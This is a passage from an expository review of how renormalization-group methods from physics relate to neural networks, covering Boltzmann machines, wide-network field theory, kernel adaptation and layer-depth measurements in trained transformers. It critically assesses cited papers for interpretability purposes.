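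A later re-examination, *A Deep Dive into the Connections Between the Renormalization Group and Deep Learning in the Ising Model* (2023), reached a similar conclusion. It found a block structure in the layers that qualitatively resembled renormalization, but comparing the weights directly with the renormalized spins showed quantitative inconsistencies. The block structure is therefore reproducible, but it doesn't imply that the couplings are right. An analyst who saw only the blocks might conclude that the hidden layer was a faithful coarse description, even though some of its statistics were wrong.

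### Keeping what predicts a distant region

Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, supplied the missing criterion of relevance. They wanted coarse variables that carry information about the rest of the system, as opposed to local fluctuations. Their method divides the system into a small block $V$, a *buffer* of spins around it, and a more distant region $R$. It then looks for the rule $p(h\,|\,V)$ that turns the block into a few hidden spins $h$ while maximizing the *mutual information*

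$$I(h;R) = \sum_{h,R} p(h,R)\,\log\frac{p(h,R)}{p(h)\,p(R)}$$

This quantity measures how much knowing $h$ reduces our uncertainty about $R$, and it is zero if the two are independent. The buffer is essential because without it, a hidden spin could score well by copying a spin at the edge of the block, which is correlated with its immediate neighbour outside for purely local reasons.

The method uses three Boltzmann machines. Ordinary training fits one to the probabilities of the block alone and another to those of the block together with its surroundings. The algorithm uses the weights of these two to estimate the mutual information, and adjusts the third machine's weights to increase it. Ordinary training therefore only estimates probabilities, while the mutual information objective selects the coarse variables. The algorithm then coarse-grains the samples with the learned rule and repeats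 the process, relearning the rule at each step.

On the Ising grid, with one hidden spin for each block of four, the algorithm gave all four spins equal weight. This is Kadanoff's block spin, which the algorithm found without being given the energy function. Koch-Janusz and Ringel then applied up to four steps to grids of 128 × 128 spins. The temperature rose if it started above the critical value and fell if it started below, as it should, and they used this flow to locate the critical value to within 1%. Their estimate of the exponent that governs how the correlation length grows near the critical temperature was 1.0 ± 0.15, and the exact value is 1.

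The harder test was the dimer model, which describes the ways of covering a grid with dominoes so that every site belongs to exactly one domino. Its useful coarse variables resemble the components of an electric field rather than larger dominoes. Physicists found them through a mathematical transformation that isn't obvious from the dominoes. The algorithm recovered them from samples alone, using 8 × 8 blocks.

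Koch-Janusz and Ringel also added pairs of extra spins that were strongly tied to each other and to nothing else. The pairs formed a conspicuous, regular pattern with no influence at long distances, and the algorithm gave them zero weight. Ordinary training would penalize a machine for ignoring the pairs, because they are part of the data it is trained to reproduce, and leaving out their correlation would increase the KL divergence. In the dimer model, the patterns that ordinary training picked out were orthogonal to the correct ones. Koch-Janusz and Ringel concluded that standard Boltzmann machines do not generally perform renormalization, contrary to the earlier claims.

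Their criterion also has a theoretical justification. Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues proved in *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* (2018) that if the coarse variables keep all of a block's information about its surroundings, the coarse description has no longer-range interactions than the original, and so preserves locality. With only a few hidden spins per block, some information will normally be lost, and the guarantee becomes approximate.

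This is a much better account of coarse-graining than the 2014 mapping, but it needs a measure of distance, which networks don't naturally have. It also counts only long-range influence as relevant. A safety auditor might care about a rare, local feature, which this method would discard for the same reason it discards the paired spins.

### The 2026 extension

Modern networks are mostly not Boltzmann machines, and Mehta and Schwab's algebra doesn't cover them. Gong and Xia (2026), in *Interpreting FCDNNs via RG on Exponential Family*, attempt a correspondence for fully connected networks, where each neuron takes input from the whole layer below. They had previously treated the one-dimensional Ising model, and they now consider continuous data $x = (x_1,\dots,x_N)$ with the distribution

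$$p(x) \propto \exp\Big[-\sum_{r=1}^{R} \theta_r \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i^2\Big)^{r}\Big]$$

The numbers $\theta_r$ act as couplings. Gong and Xia treat the output of the network's *feature layer*, the last layer before its final answer, as a second physical system with an energy function of the same form and its own couplings $\tilde\theta_r$. Their theorem states that as training approaches an optimum, the $\tilde\theta_r$ converge to the fixed-point values that renormalization gives for the data. They take this to mean that training is equivalent to renormalization and that the network extracts the data's main features as renormalization does.

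The theorem assumes that the fixed points exist, that the feature layer's correlation functions stay the same throughout training, and that the feature system keeps the same partition function (the sum that defines the free energy) as the data. These are strong conditions, and the last two are much of what one would hope to discover by studying a trained network. The theorem also assumes training by simulated annealing, a form of gradient descent with gradually decreasing noise, although Gong and Xia expect the argument to carry over to the more usual stochastic gradient descent.

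Gong and Xia show that, under their definitions and assumptions, two sets of couplings have the same limit. As with Mehta and Schwab, this doesn't show that a network trained in the usual way removes fine detail and keeps what matters at large scales. Their flow runs along training time, so it doesn't describe what each layer removes. For continuous data, they replace coarse-graining, the half of the renormalization step that an interpreter most needs, with a change of scale.

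The agreement on fixed points is also weak evidence in the easiest case to check, the Ising chain. In the earlier result for that chain, the feature layer's coupling goes to zero, as it does under decimation. But every chain with finite coupling reaches this limit, so the limit does not distinguish one chain from another. Similarly, the fixed point in the new theorem depends on the distribution of the inputs but not on the labels. Two networks trained on the same inputs for different tasks would therefore have the same limiting couplings, and an analyst would need another quantity to tell them apart.

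## Field theory for wide networks

A Boltzmann machine has an energy function by design, which makes it easy to compare with a magnet. Ordinary networks have no energy function, but physicists can construct one for a very wide network, one with a large number $N$ of neurons in each layer. They treat the network's output as a *field*, a quantity with a value at every point, where the points are the possible inputs.

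### Random networks of infinite width

Consider a network with one hidden layer and one output:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $w_j$ holds the incoming weights of neuron $j$, $\sigma$ is the neuron's nonlinear function, and $a_j$ is its outgoing weight. Before training, all the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero. Each $a_j$ has variance $1/N$, which keeps the typical size of the output the same at any network width $N$. For any fixed input, the output is a sum of $N$ small, independent random terms, so by the central limit theorem its distribution approaches a Gaussian as $N$ grows.

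The same argument works for several inputs at once, so the outputs at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A distribution over functions with this property is a *Gaussian process*. Since the average output is zero, the process depends only on how outputs at different inputs vary together, which the *kernel* describes:

$$K(x,x') = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x)f(x')\big] = \mathbb{E}_w\big[\sigma(w\cdot x)\,\sigma(w\cdot x')\big]$$

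For example, suppose $\sigma$ is ReLU, which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The correlation between the outputs for two inputs is then 1 if the inputs point in the same direction, 0.32 if they are at right angles, and 0 if they point in opposite directions.

In deeper networks the argument applies to each layer in turn, and Roberts, Yaida and Hanin use this recursion to study depth. Other architectures have similar limits. Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025) write in *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* that a transformer's outputs become Gaussian as the number of attention heads grows, although networks in practice rarely reach this limit.

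Training depends on a different kernel, the *neural tangent kernel* that PIRAMID used in its experiments. For a network with weights $\theta_\alpha$, it is

$$\Theta(x,x') = \sum_\alpha \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_\alpha}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial \theta_\alpha}$$

If training reduces half the squared error on examples $x_\mu$ with correct answers $y_\mu$, in very small steps at a rate $\eta$, the output at any input $x$ changes as

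$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = -\eta \sum_\mu \Theta(x,x_\mu)\,\big[f(x_\mu) - y_\mu\big]$$

In the infinite-width limit with the usual scaling of weights, each weight barely moves, so the kernel $\Theta$ stays fixed throughout training and we can solve the equation exactly. But with a fixed kernel, the network never learns new features. Researchers call this *lazy* learning.

### Interactions at finite width

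Field theorists describe a probability distribution by its *action* $S$, which is minus the logarithm of the probability, up to a constant. For a Gaussian process,

$$P[f] \propto e^{-S[f]}, \qquad S[f] = \frac{1}{2}\iint f(x)\,K^{-1}(x,x')\,f(x')\,dx\,dx'$$

where $K^{-1}$ is the inverse of the kernel, analogous to the inverse of a matrix. Because this action is quadratic in $f$, the kernel determines every higher correlation. The average product of four outputs, for instance, is $K_{12}K_{34} + K_{13}K_{24} + K_{14}K_{23}$, one term for each way of pairing the inputs. Physicists call this a *free* theory, since its particles would pass one another without interacting. If we split $f$ into kernel eigenmodes, the action becomes a sum with one term per mode, so the modes are independent.

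At finite width the sum over neurons is not exactly Gaussian, and the action acquires interaction terms. Each neuron contributes an amount of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ to the output. Its contribution to a correlation among $r$ outputs, after we subtract everything that lower-order correlations explain, is of order $N^{-r/2}$. Adding up $N$ independent neurons gives

$$N \times N^{-r/2} = \frac{1}{N^{\,r/2-1}}$$

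The quartic term ($r=4$) is therefore of order $1/N$ and the sextic term ($r=6$) of order $1/N^2$. The table shows the corrections for a random ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, with percentages relative to the Gaussian value.

| | $N = 100$ | $N = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the quartic term, $1/N$ | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Correction to the average of $f^4$, $5/N$ | 5% | 0.05% |
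| Order of the sextic term, $1/N^2$ | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |
| Purely sextic correction to the average of $f^6$, $44/N^2$ | 0.44% | 0.000044% |

Making the network 100 times wider shrinks the quartic correction by a factor of 100 and the sextic one by a factor of 10,000, so for a wide random network one can keep the quartic correction and ignore the higher-order ones.

### A theory of the output

Halverson, Maiti and Stoner (2020), in *Neural Networks and Quantum Field Theory*, developed this idea into a method for predicting the statistics of random networks. They add two terms to the action,

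$$\int \big[\lambda f(x)^4 + \kappa f(x)^6\big]\,dx$$

and adjust the quadratic part so that the kernel remains correct. Odd powers are absent because a random network is as likely to produce $-f$ as $f$. The couplings $\lambda$ and $\kappa$ are of order $1/N$ and $1/N^2$. The method measures an average product of four outputs, works out $\lambda$ from it, and uses that value to predict other averages.

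To check this, Halverson and colleagues drew random networks with one hidden layer and a single number as input. They drew ten million for each combination of three nonlinear functions and ten widths between 2 and 1,000. Deviations from Gaussian statistics fell as $1/N$, as expected. A coupling fitted to products of four outputs also corrected most of the error in the Gaussian prediction for products of six. A single constant coupling predicted the four-output deviations on inputs not used in the fit, with an average error of about 0.03% or less.

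These tests were easier than they sound. The ReLU networks had no biases and received only positive inputs, so each one computed $f(x) = x f(1)$, and all its correlations follow from the statistics of one random number, $f(1)$. For the other two activation functions, every input lay within 0.012 of zero, where the output hardly varies. The experiments confirm how the corrections depend on width, but they give little evidence that one or two couplings would be enough over a realistic range of inputs.

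Renormalization enters through that range of inputs. The integral over $x$ can be infinite, so Halverson and colleagues use a regulator that restricts $x$ to values between $-\Lambda$ and $\Lambda$. In the ReLU case, the integral multiplying $\lambda$ grows as $\Lambda^5$, so if the cutoff $\Lambda$ doubles, $\lambda$ must be divided by 32 to keep the predictions the same. For images, they compare $\Lambda$ to an extreme of brightness or darkness far beyond the images of interest. Adjusting $\lambda$ with the cutoff in this way doesn't merge neurons or remove any part of the network's computation, so it is not much use to someone who wants a simpler account of that computation.

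The theory also describes a population of networks, whereas an auditor has to examine a particular one. Halverson and colleagues postponed the study of trained networks, arguing that the method should still work for those that remain close to Gaussian. Many later papers use networks to build field theories that interest physicists, as the titles *Fermions and Supersymmetry in Neural Network Field Theories* (2025) and *Neural Network Field Theory and the AdS/CFT Correspondence* (2026) suggest. Some work covers transformers, including *Effective Theory of Transformers at Initialization*, which, as its title indicates, concerns networks before training.

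### A theory of the activations

*The edge of chaos* (Grosvenor and Jefferson, 2021) constructs a field theory of the activations inside a deep network. If the random weights have a small variance, different inputs produce almost the same activations after a few layers. If the variance is large, even nearly identical inputs soon produce unrelated activations. The edge of chaos is the boundary between these regimes, where differences between inputs survive through the greatest number of layers.

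Grosvenor and Jefferson calculate the depth over which such information persists, and how finite width changes that depth. The finite-width correction depends on the ratio of depth to width. For a network of 20 layers, this ratio is 0.2 at width $N = 100$ and 0.002 at $N = 10{,}000$. The result helps explain which initial weights make a deep network trainable. The theory assumes random weights, so it describes how well a network transmits information before training.

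### What training does to the expansion

A small value of $1/N$ doesn't guarantee a small correction once training begins. Ringel and colleagues find that the correction contains sums over all $P$ training examples. The part that reflects the beginnings of feature learning is proportional to $P^2/N$ times the cube of the network's remaining error. If that error falls as $P^{-\alpha/2}$, the correction scales as

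$$\frac{P^{\,2-3\alpha/2}}{N}$$

This correction stays small as the dataset grows only if $\alpha$ is greater than $4/3$. Ringel and colleagues cite measured values of about 1 in some settings and between 0.26 and 0.58 in others. At these values, adding data at fixed width eventually makes the correction large. Widening the network in proportion to $\sqrt{P}$ doesn't prevent this if $\alpha$ is below 1.

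They conclude that the expansion in $1/N$ converges poorly unless $P$ is much smaller than $N$. A network with 10,000 neurons per layer looks almost perfectly Gaussian in the table above, but training it on a million examples would put it far outside this range.

The expansion has nevertheless been useful to engineers. They often choose settings such as the learning rate on a small network and rescale them for a large one, and the leading $1/N$ correction gives a rule for the rescaling. The rule seems to work even when $P$ is large, and nobody has fully explained why. Ringel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no renormalization argument for keeping some corrections and dropping others.

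### The nearly Gaussian background

Alignment researchers want to apply this theory to trained networks, where the expansion is least reliable. The post *Renormalization Redux* suggested starting from the infinite-width limit and adding corrections until the theory resembled a real network. It also described a more ambitious goal, a field theory that would work at finite width without relying on small corrections.

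In the comments, the PIBBSS researchers said they do not believe real AI systems are close to Gaussian. A Gaussian model can represent correlations in the data but no other regularities. They hoped instead to describe a network with a hierarchy of theories, each accounting for what the simpler one before it missed. Once an interpretation captured all the behaviour that generalizes to new data, the finest remaining layer would be nearly Gaussian. This picture and their comparison to impurities in a metal amount to a conjecture that a few strongly interacting circuits sit on top of a nearly Gaussian background. The researcher who wrote the reply said they were more optimistic about this picture than Greenspan was.

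The conjecture suggests a modest test for structure that an interpretation has missed. Analysts usually score an interpretation by the size of its error, which is the difference between the network and the interpretation. The PIBBSS researchers propose also modelling this error as nearly Gaussian noise. An analyst could then replace the error with random noise that has the same correlations. If the network's behaviour changed, the error must have contained structure that the interpretation missed. Unchanged behaviour would be weaker evidence that nothing was missed, since the test inputs might not trigger a rare behaviour.

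The conjecture has little direct evidence so far. *Renormalization Redux* cites experiments by David Berman and co-workers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, in which a renormalized theory predicted results significantly better than the infinite-width theory did. But the post warns that the improvement probably won't extend to networks that need to learn rich features, because Gaussian methods are enough to learn MNIST.

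The proposal also required a decision about what counts as a scale. The 2025 post listed width, depth and some property of the data as scales of interest, but described the relations among them as unclear. By 2026, Greenspan and colleagues no longer treated width as a direction for coarse-graining, but as a control parameter that helps determine whether a network learns features or stays close to the lazy limit. This seems right, because changing the width $N$ produces a different network, whereas an interpreter needs to remove detail from an existing one.

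### Rescaling the kernel or adapting it

Feature learning is the hardest test for any nearly Gaussian description. The infinite-width limit can miss major differences between networks. Convolutional networks, unlike fully connected ones, apply the same weights to every patch of an input. Yet Ringel and colleagues point out that a simple linear convolutional network has the same infinite-width kernel as a fully connected one, so the kernel does not reflect this weight sharing.

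They review two ways to correct the kernel without assuming that the corrections are small. *Kernel rescaling* divides the whole kernel by a single number $Q$, which depends on the data, the target and the width:

$$K(x,x') \;\to\; \frac{K(x,x')}{Q}$$

Qianyi Li and Haim Sompolinsky introduced the approach in 2021 for deep linear networks, and Pacelli and co-workers extended it to nonlinear ones in 2023. It accurately predicts test performance for linear networks and, according to Ringel and colleagues, for some nonlinear networks trained on real data.

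Rescaling changes every kernel eigenvalue by the same factor, so it can't make a useful pattern easier to learn relative to a useless one. This matters when a target has both a linear and a quadratic part. With $d$ input numbers, a rescaled kernel needs on the order of $d^2$ examples to learn the quadratic part. A real network can sometimes learn it from on the order of $d$ examples, because learning the linear part helps it identify which input directions matter.

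*Kernel adaptation* allows the kernel to change shape. It treats each layer's kernel as an unknown and solves for all of them together, because the prediction error determines how the weights spread out, the weights determine the kernels, and the kernels determine the error.

Ringel and colleagues work this out for a linear convolutional network with $C$ channels (sets of shared weights), which divides its input into $M$ patches of $S$ numbers each. The correct answer depends on only one direction within a patch. Before training, the weights have variance $1/S$ in every direction. After training, the variance in the irrelevant directions is still $1/S$, but in the useful direction it has a new value $c$. If the network learns the target well, $c$ approximately satisfies

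$$c^2 - \frac{c}{S} - \frac{\chi M}{CS} = 0$$

Here the initial variance of the outgoing weights is reduced by a factor of $\chi$, so more of the learning has to happen in the earlier weights. For $S = 50$, $M = 10$, $C = 1{,}000$ and $\chi = 100$, $c$ is about 0.15, compared with 0.02 in the other directions. The useful direction therefore has a kernel eigenvalue about 7.6 times as large as the others.

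As a result, the network needs fewer examples. When $M$, $S$ and $C$ grow in proportion and $\chi$ stays fixed, the theory predicts that the required number grows as $d^{3/4}$, where $d = MS$ is the input size, while the infinite-width theory predicts growth in proportion to $d$. An input 16 times as large would require 8 times as many examples under the first prediction and 16 times as many under the second. Experiments with trained networks agreed with the $d^{3/4}$ prediction.

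Adaptation neglects corrections of order $1/\chi$ and usually treats the inputs to each neuron's nonlinear function as Gaussian, an assumption researchers have to check case by case. Ringel and colleagues report that Noa Rubin and co-workers later added the leading corrections, which accounted for much of the rescaling effect in networks with the usual weight scaling.

The two methods can also agree on a network's output but disagree about its hidden layers. Ringel and colleagues show that, for a two-layer linear network with large $\chi$, an adapted kernel stretched in one direction gives essentially the same average predictions as a uniformly rescaled one. An analyst would therefore have to examine the weights or activations to tell which theory describes the hidden layer correctly.

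In the infinite-width limit, signals are Gaussian and the kernel is fixed, but these results show that a network can learn features while its signals remain approximately Gaussian, provided that the kernel changes. The background in the PIBBSS conjecture might therefore be nearly Gaussian even in a trained network, but an analyst would have to use the trained kernel. PIRAMID's experiments on modular addition, which computed the tangent kernel from the trained weights, are consistent with this approach.

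An adapted kernel describes much less than a circuit does. In the convolutional example, the weights of every channel follow the same distribution, so the theory can identify which directions in the input matter but can't assign different roles to different channels. The circuit for closing quotation marks depends on such differences in role. Some researchers replace the single Gaussian with a mixture of several, which allows neurons to fall into distinct groups. Ringel and colleagues note that much about feature learning remains to be understood, including what happens when neurons become strongly correlated, as they do when a network has few parameters for the amount of data.

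## Layer depth as the scale

Depth is the scale people usually have in mind when they compare neural networks to renormalization. Unlike width, it orders the steps inside a single network. On this view, the early layers pick out edges in an image of a cat, later layers assemble the edges into fur, and the last ones find ears and a tail. Roberts and Yaida try to make this idea precise in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a book based on research with Boris Hanin. They start with networks whose weights are still random.

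### How similarity changes with depth

Roberts and Yaida follow the *preactivations* $z$, the weighted sums that neurons form before applying their nonlinear function $\sigma$. Each weight is random with variance $C_W/n$, where $n$ is the number of neurons in a layer. Each neuron also adds a random constant, its bias, with variance $C_b$. The kernel $K^{(\ell)}_{\alpha\beta}$ is the average product of a neuron's preactivations for two inputs $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at layer $\ell$. In a very wide network it obeys

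$$K^{(\ell+1)}_{\alpha\beta} = C_b + C_W\,\big\langle \sigma(z_\alpha)\,\sigma(z_\beta)\big\rangle_{K^{(\ell)}}$$

where the brackets denote an average over Gaussian $z_\alpha$ and $z_\beta$ whose variances and covariance come from the previous layer's kernel. The lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them fix the starting values.

Now take two nearly identical inputs of equal length, and suppose that the typical size of the preactivations has settled down. The squared distance $D$ between the two sets of preactivations then changes by a constant factor at each layer:

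$$D^{(\ell+1)} \approx \chi\,D^{(\ell)}, \qquad \chi = C_W\,\big\langle \sigma'(z)^2\big\rangle$$

The edge of chaos is the *critical line* $\chi = 1$. The distance shrinks from layer to layer when $\chi < 1$ (the *ordered phase*) and grows when $\chi > 1$ (the *chaotic phase*). According to *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019), in the limit of great depth an ordered network gives the same output for every input, while a chaotic one computes a function that is discontinuous everywhere. Large biases favour the ordered phase because every input receives the same bias, which eventually outweighs the differences between inputs, according to *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023).

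With $\chi = 0.9$, only 0.5% of $D$ remains after 50 layers. *Deep Information Propagation* (2016) expresses this decay as a depth scale, $-1/\log\chi$ in the ordered phase, or about 9.5 layers here. The depth scale becomes infinite at the critical line, much as a magnet's correlation length does at its critical temperature.

Roberts and Yaida add the condition that the overall size of the signals should neither explode nor vanish. For ReLU networks, both conditions give $C_b = 0$ and $C_W = 2$, a setting that engineers already used. Even with this setting, inputs slowly become more alike. Two inputs at right angles have a correlation of 0.32 after one ReLU layer, 0.49 after two, 0.74 after five and 0.87 after ten. The remaining difference eventually shrinks as $1/\ell^2$, much more slowly than the exponential loss in the ordered phase.

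### What each step removes

Roberts and Yaida coarse-grain a network by starting with the joint probability distribution of all layers' preactivations and summing over the earlier layers one at a time, until only the last layer's distribution remains. This leaves the output's statistics exactly the same, as decimation does for the surviving spins.

The step removes earlier layers' values but doesn't merge neurons or reduce their number, so the last hidden layer can be as wide as the first. It also averages over all random choices of weights. In a single trained network, the weights are fixed and each layer's values determine the next layer's, so there is no such average to take.

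The recursion does well on one of the tests for a middle level, that a description should predict itself. In the infinite-width limit, the kernel at one layer is enough to calculate the kernel at the next. At large but finite width, one must also track $V$, the part of the correlation among four preactivations that the kernel doesn't explain. At the critical setting, its size relative to the kernel is approximately

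$$\frac{V^{(\ell)}}{n\,(K^{(\ell)})^2} \approx 5\,\frac{\ell}{n} \;\;\text{(ReLU)}, \qquad \frac{2}{3}\,\frac{\ell}{n} \;\;\text{(tanh)}$$

Tanh is a smooth, S-shaped alternative to ReLU. The correction grows with depth for both functions, so it is relevant in the renormalization sense. If it shrank, very deep networks would behave like infinitely wide ones. For a ReLU network with 20 layers of 100 neurons, the ratio is about 1 and the expansion is useless. With 10,000 neurons per layer, it is about 0.01. The growth in proportion to $\ell/n$ is universal across the two kinds of function, but the coefficient differs. *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021) argues that successful networks have a small but nonzero depth-to-width ratio, because at zero they can't learn new features.

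However, the recursion uses only the lengths of the inputs and the angles between them, so it does not capture the progression from edges to ears. It treats two photographs of the same cat the same way as two photographs of different animals if the lengths and angles match. Any tendency to keep the cat and drop the background has to come from training.

### Trained networks without attention

Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026), in *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure*, looked for that preference in small trained networks. Their data came from *Markov chains*, random sequences in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the one before it. The chains used 16 different symbols. Their correlation length, the number of steps over which a chain forgets its past, was about 1.2 in one case and 6.7 in the other. The network had six blocks and represented each position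 by 64 numbers. It learned to fill in hidden symbols, which made up about 15% of each 64-symbol sequence. The blocks contained MLPs but no attention, so no information passed between positions.

Haggi-Mani and Rish measured two quantities at each layer. *Effective rank* estimates how many independent directions the activations occupy. If $p_i$ is the share of the $i$-th singular value (the strength of the activations along the $i$-th direction), then

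$$\rho = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

This equals $k$ when the activations are spread evenly over $k$ directions. *Kernel drift* measures how much a layer changes the pattern of similarities among inputs. It is one minus the centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score between 0 and 1 that ignores rotations and overall scale.

Effective rank fell from 14.4 at the input to 1.7 after the sixth block for the short-memory chain, but stayed between about 8 and 11 for the long-memory chain. In the long-memory network, almost all the change occurred at the second block, where drift was 0.56, and at the last, where it was 0.38. Drift was below 0.005 in the three blocks between them. Haggi-Mani and Rish interpret this plateau as a fixed point and conclude that the network keeps only what is relevant to its predictions.

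The experiment can't support that conclusion because, as Haggi-Mani and Rish themselves note, a network without attention can't use context. At a hidden position it receives a vector of zeros, whatever the neighbouring symbols are, so the best it can do is predict how often each symbol occurs overall. The network never receives information about a symbol's surroundings, and keeping such information wouldn't improve its predictions.

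I think the problem is worse than the researchers acknowledge. The training loss was computed only at hidden positions, which all look the same to this network, but they measured effective rank on sequences with nothing hidden. The loss therefore never depended directly on the activations they measured. Because the network processes each symbol in isolation, a chain's correlation length can affect it only through sampling noise. The systematic difference between the two chains is in their symbol frequencies, which are nearly even in the short-memory chain and very uneven in the other.

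The collapse in rank, whatever its cause, also came oddly late. The short-memory network didn't need it to do the task, because it reached nearly the best possible loss within very few steps. Rank at the third block stayed near 8 until step 8,000 of 10,000 and only then dropped to 3.4.

Haggi-Mani and Rish did catch another misleading result. When they averaged the activations over each sequence before measuring rank, the long-memory network seemed to compress its data by a factor of 6.5. But a slow chain lingers on a few symbols, so the sequence averages fall into a few clusters even if the network does nothing. When they measured each position separately, the apparent compression disappeared.

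### Adding attention

In a follow-up, Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026), in *Relevant and Irrelevant*, gave each block one attention head and compared the result with a new attention-free network. Effective rank now changed with depth as follows:

| Network and chain | Input | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attention, short memory | 15.4 | 14.8 | 9.6 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
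| No attention, long memory | 12.7 | 11.9 | 8.4 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Attention, short memory | 15.5 | 20.2 | 11.6 | 6.4 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Attention, long memory | 12.9 | 25.4 | 26.7 | 26.8 | 26.0 | 24.9 | 24.0 |

The second row contradicts the main finding of the earlier paper. Without attention, rank now collapses for the long-memory chain almost exactly as it does for the short-memory one, even though the network design and correlation length are the same as before. The follow-up repeats the earlier finding in its introduction but doesn't reconcile the two results. Selective compression in attention-free networks therefore fails the test of stability across training runs.

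The results with attention are more informative because these networks can use context. On the short-memory chain, attention barely changed the loss. On the long-memory chain, the final loss with attention was 0.195 nats below the best achievable without context (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), while the final loss without attention was 0.017 nats above it. Effective rank roughly doubled at the first block and stayed high. This is the opposite of removing detail, because attention adds information about other symbols to each position.

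Haggi-Mani and Rish switched off the heads one at a time to find out which mattered, measuring how much closer the activations came to those of the attention-free network. Removing the first block's head raised the similarity by 0.119, while removing any later head raised it by at most 0.027. They concede that this may simply reflect the first head's position, as it receives the symbols before any other block has processed them.

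### Is attention a relevant perturbation?

Haggi-Mani and Rish treat attention as a disturbance to a fixed point $x^*$ of the attention-free network, a set of activations to which the MLP adds nothing. They ask whether the disturbance is relevant or irrelevant, with each block counting as one renormalization step. To first order, adding attention moves the fixed point by

$$\delta = -(M^*)^{-1}(a+b)$$

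Here $a$ is what attention adds at $x^*$, $b$ is what the MLP then adds in response, and the matrix $M^*$ describes how the block's total addition changes with the activations. In one dimension, with $a + b = 0.1$, the shift is 0.2 if $M^* = -0.5$ but 10 if $M^* = -0.01$.

The formula assumes a small shift, so it fails on the long-memory chain, the case where attention matters most. Haggi-Mani and Rish take this failure as confirmation that attention is relevant there. But they didn't measure $M^*$, and they acknowledge that a large $a + b$ could also explain the result. Even without renormalization, anyone would expect attention to help only when there is useful context.

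The short-memory chain, where the formula should work, is a better test. Haggi-Mani and Rish predicted that the two networks would reach the same loss with similar activations. The losses matched, but the CKA similarity between the networks was only 0.10, lower than the 0.34 on the long-memory chain, where attention supposedly produces a completely different fixed point. The order reverses with a distance measure that also accounts for the size of the activations, which gives 0.99 on the short-memory chain and 17.3 on the long-memory chain.

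They also predicted that a network with attention would preserve the chain's slowly fading patterns for more layers than its quickly fading ones. They added small disturbances along each pattern and fitted the number of layers over which each faded. On the long-memory chain, this ranged from 1.3 to 6.8 layers with attention, but only from 1.8 to 2.3 without it. But the order in which the disturbances faded matched the prediction poorly. A disturbance along a pattern with a correlation length of 0.5 lasted 6.6 layers, while one along a pattern with a correlation length of 4.7 lasted 4.0. According to Haggi-Mani and Rish, this is because each disturbance excited several of the network's own modes at once.

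Both papers have a deeper problem, which is that a network has no single map to iterate. In the Ising chain, the same decimation rule applies at every step, so it makes sense to ask which coupling the rule leaves unchanged. Each block in a network has its own weights, so one block may move a point that the previous block left unchanged. Haggi-Mani and Rish mention that the layers don't share weights, but treat neighbouring blocks on the plateau as approximately the same. Low drift shows that those blocks change the activations little on the inputs tested, but not that the activations would stay the same if more blocks followed. The last block moves them a long way.

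### Measurements in pretrained language models

In large transformers, low drift is even weaker evidence of a fixed point. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, point out that the residual stream is a running total, so neighbouring layers look alike even if each one adds something new. If every layer adds an equally large update unrelated to all the others, the similarity between layers $\ell$ and $\ell+1$ is $\ell/(\ell+1)$, and drift at layer 30 is only about 3%.

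Gahtan and colleagues summarize the similarities between all pairs of layers as an effective number of distinct layers. In this idealized case, the number is $2L/(L+1)$ for a network with $L$ layers, which is always below 2. In fifteen of sixteen language models, the measured number was 20% to 44% below this value, largely because the layers' updates were correlated. The researchers warn against concluding that the models waste their depth. If the updates were equally large, the running total would give drifts of roughly 0.2 at the plateau in Haggi-Mani and Rish's small networks, so the running total alone doesn't explain the plateau. But one very large early update could produce it by making the later ones small in comparison.

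Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, compared eight pretrained models with 156 untrained runs. At each layer, they measured how easily documents can be told apart by their average activations, and the number of directions in which activations vary within a document. Untrained networks with small weights mostly drifted towards a collapse of the variation within each document. Those with large weights mostly drifted towards noise in which documents are hard to tell apart. These outcomes resemble the ordered and chaotic phases. The trained models all entered one small region, typically within the first 11% of their depth, and stayed there. Their number of directions changed little with depth and settled near 117, with no sign of the collapse seen in the untrained networks with small weights.

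Song and colleagues fitted an equation of motion to these paths and found that the trained models' region attracts nearby paths. This is the closest thing to a fixed point reported in full-sized models, but the attraction is weak. Deviations shrink by about 1% per layer, so roughly two-thirds of a deviation would remain after 40 layers, and at each layer random variation outweighs the attraction. The fit also assumes that one equation holds for all layers, which is the assumption most in doubt.

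Whether a language model loses dimensions with depth depends on how dimension is measured. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) reports that local dimension, the number of directions in which a point's nearest neighbours spread out, falls with depth in five of seven models, while effective rank over the whole set of activations rises. These trends are compatible, since a crumpled sheet of paper is two-dimensional up close but extends in three dimensions overall. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), intrinsic dimension rises and then falls in all six models tested, peaking at about 19 to 22 in activations with 768 to 2,048 components.

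The measurement closest to the physicists' idea of relevance is how sensitive the residual stream's final state is to small changes at an earlier layer. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, calculated this sensitivity and used a form of effective rank to count the directions in which changes survive. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model whose residual stream has 4,096 components, the count was about 436 for changes passing through only the last layer and 6.7 for the whole network. Training produces much of this narrowing. In OLMo, another open model, the count for the whole network was about 326 before training and 42 near the end of training.

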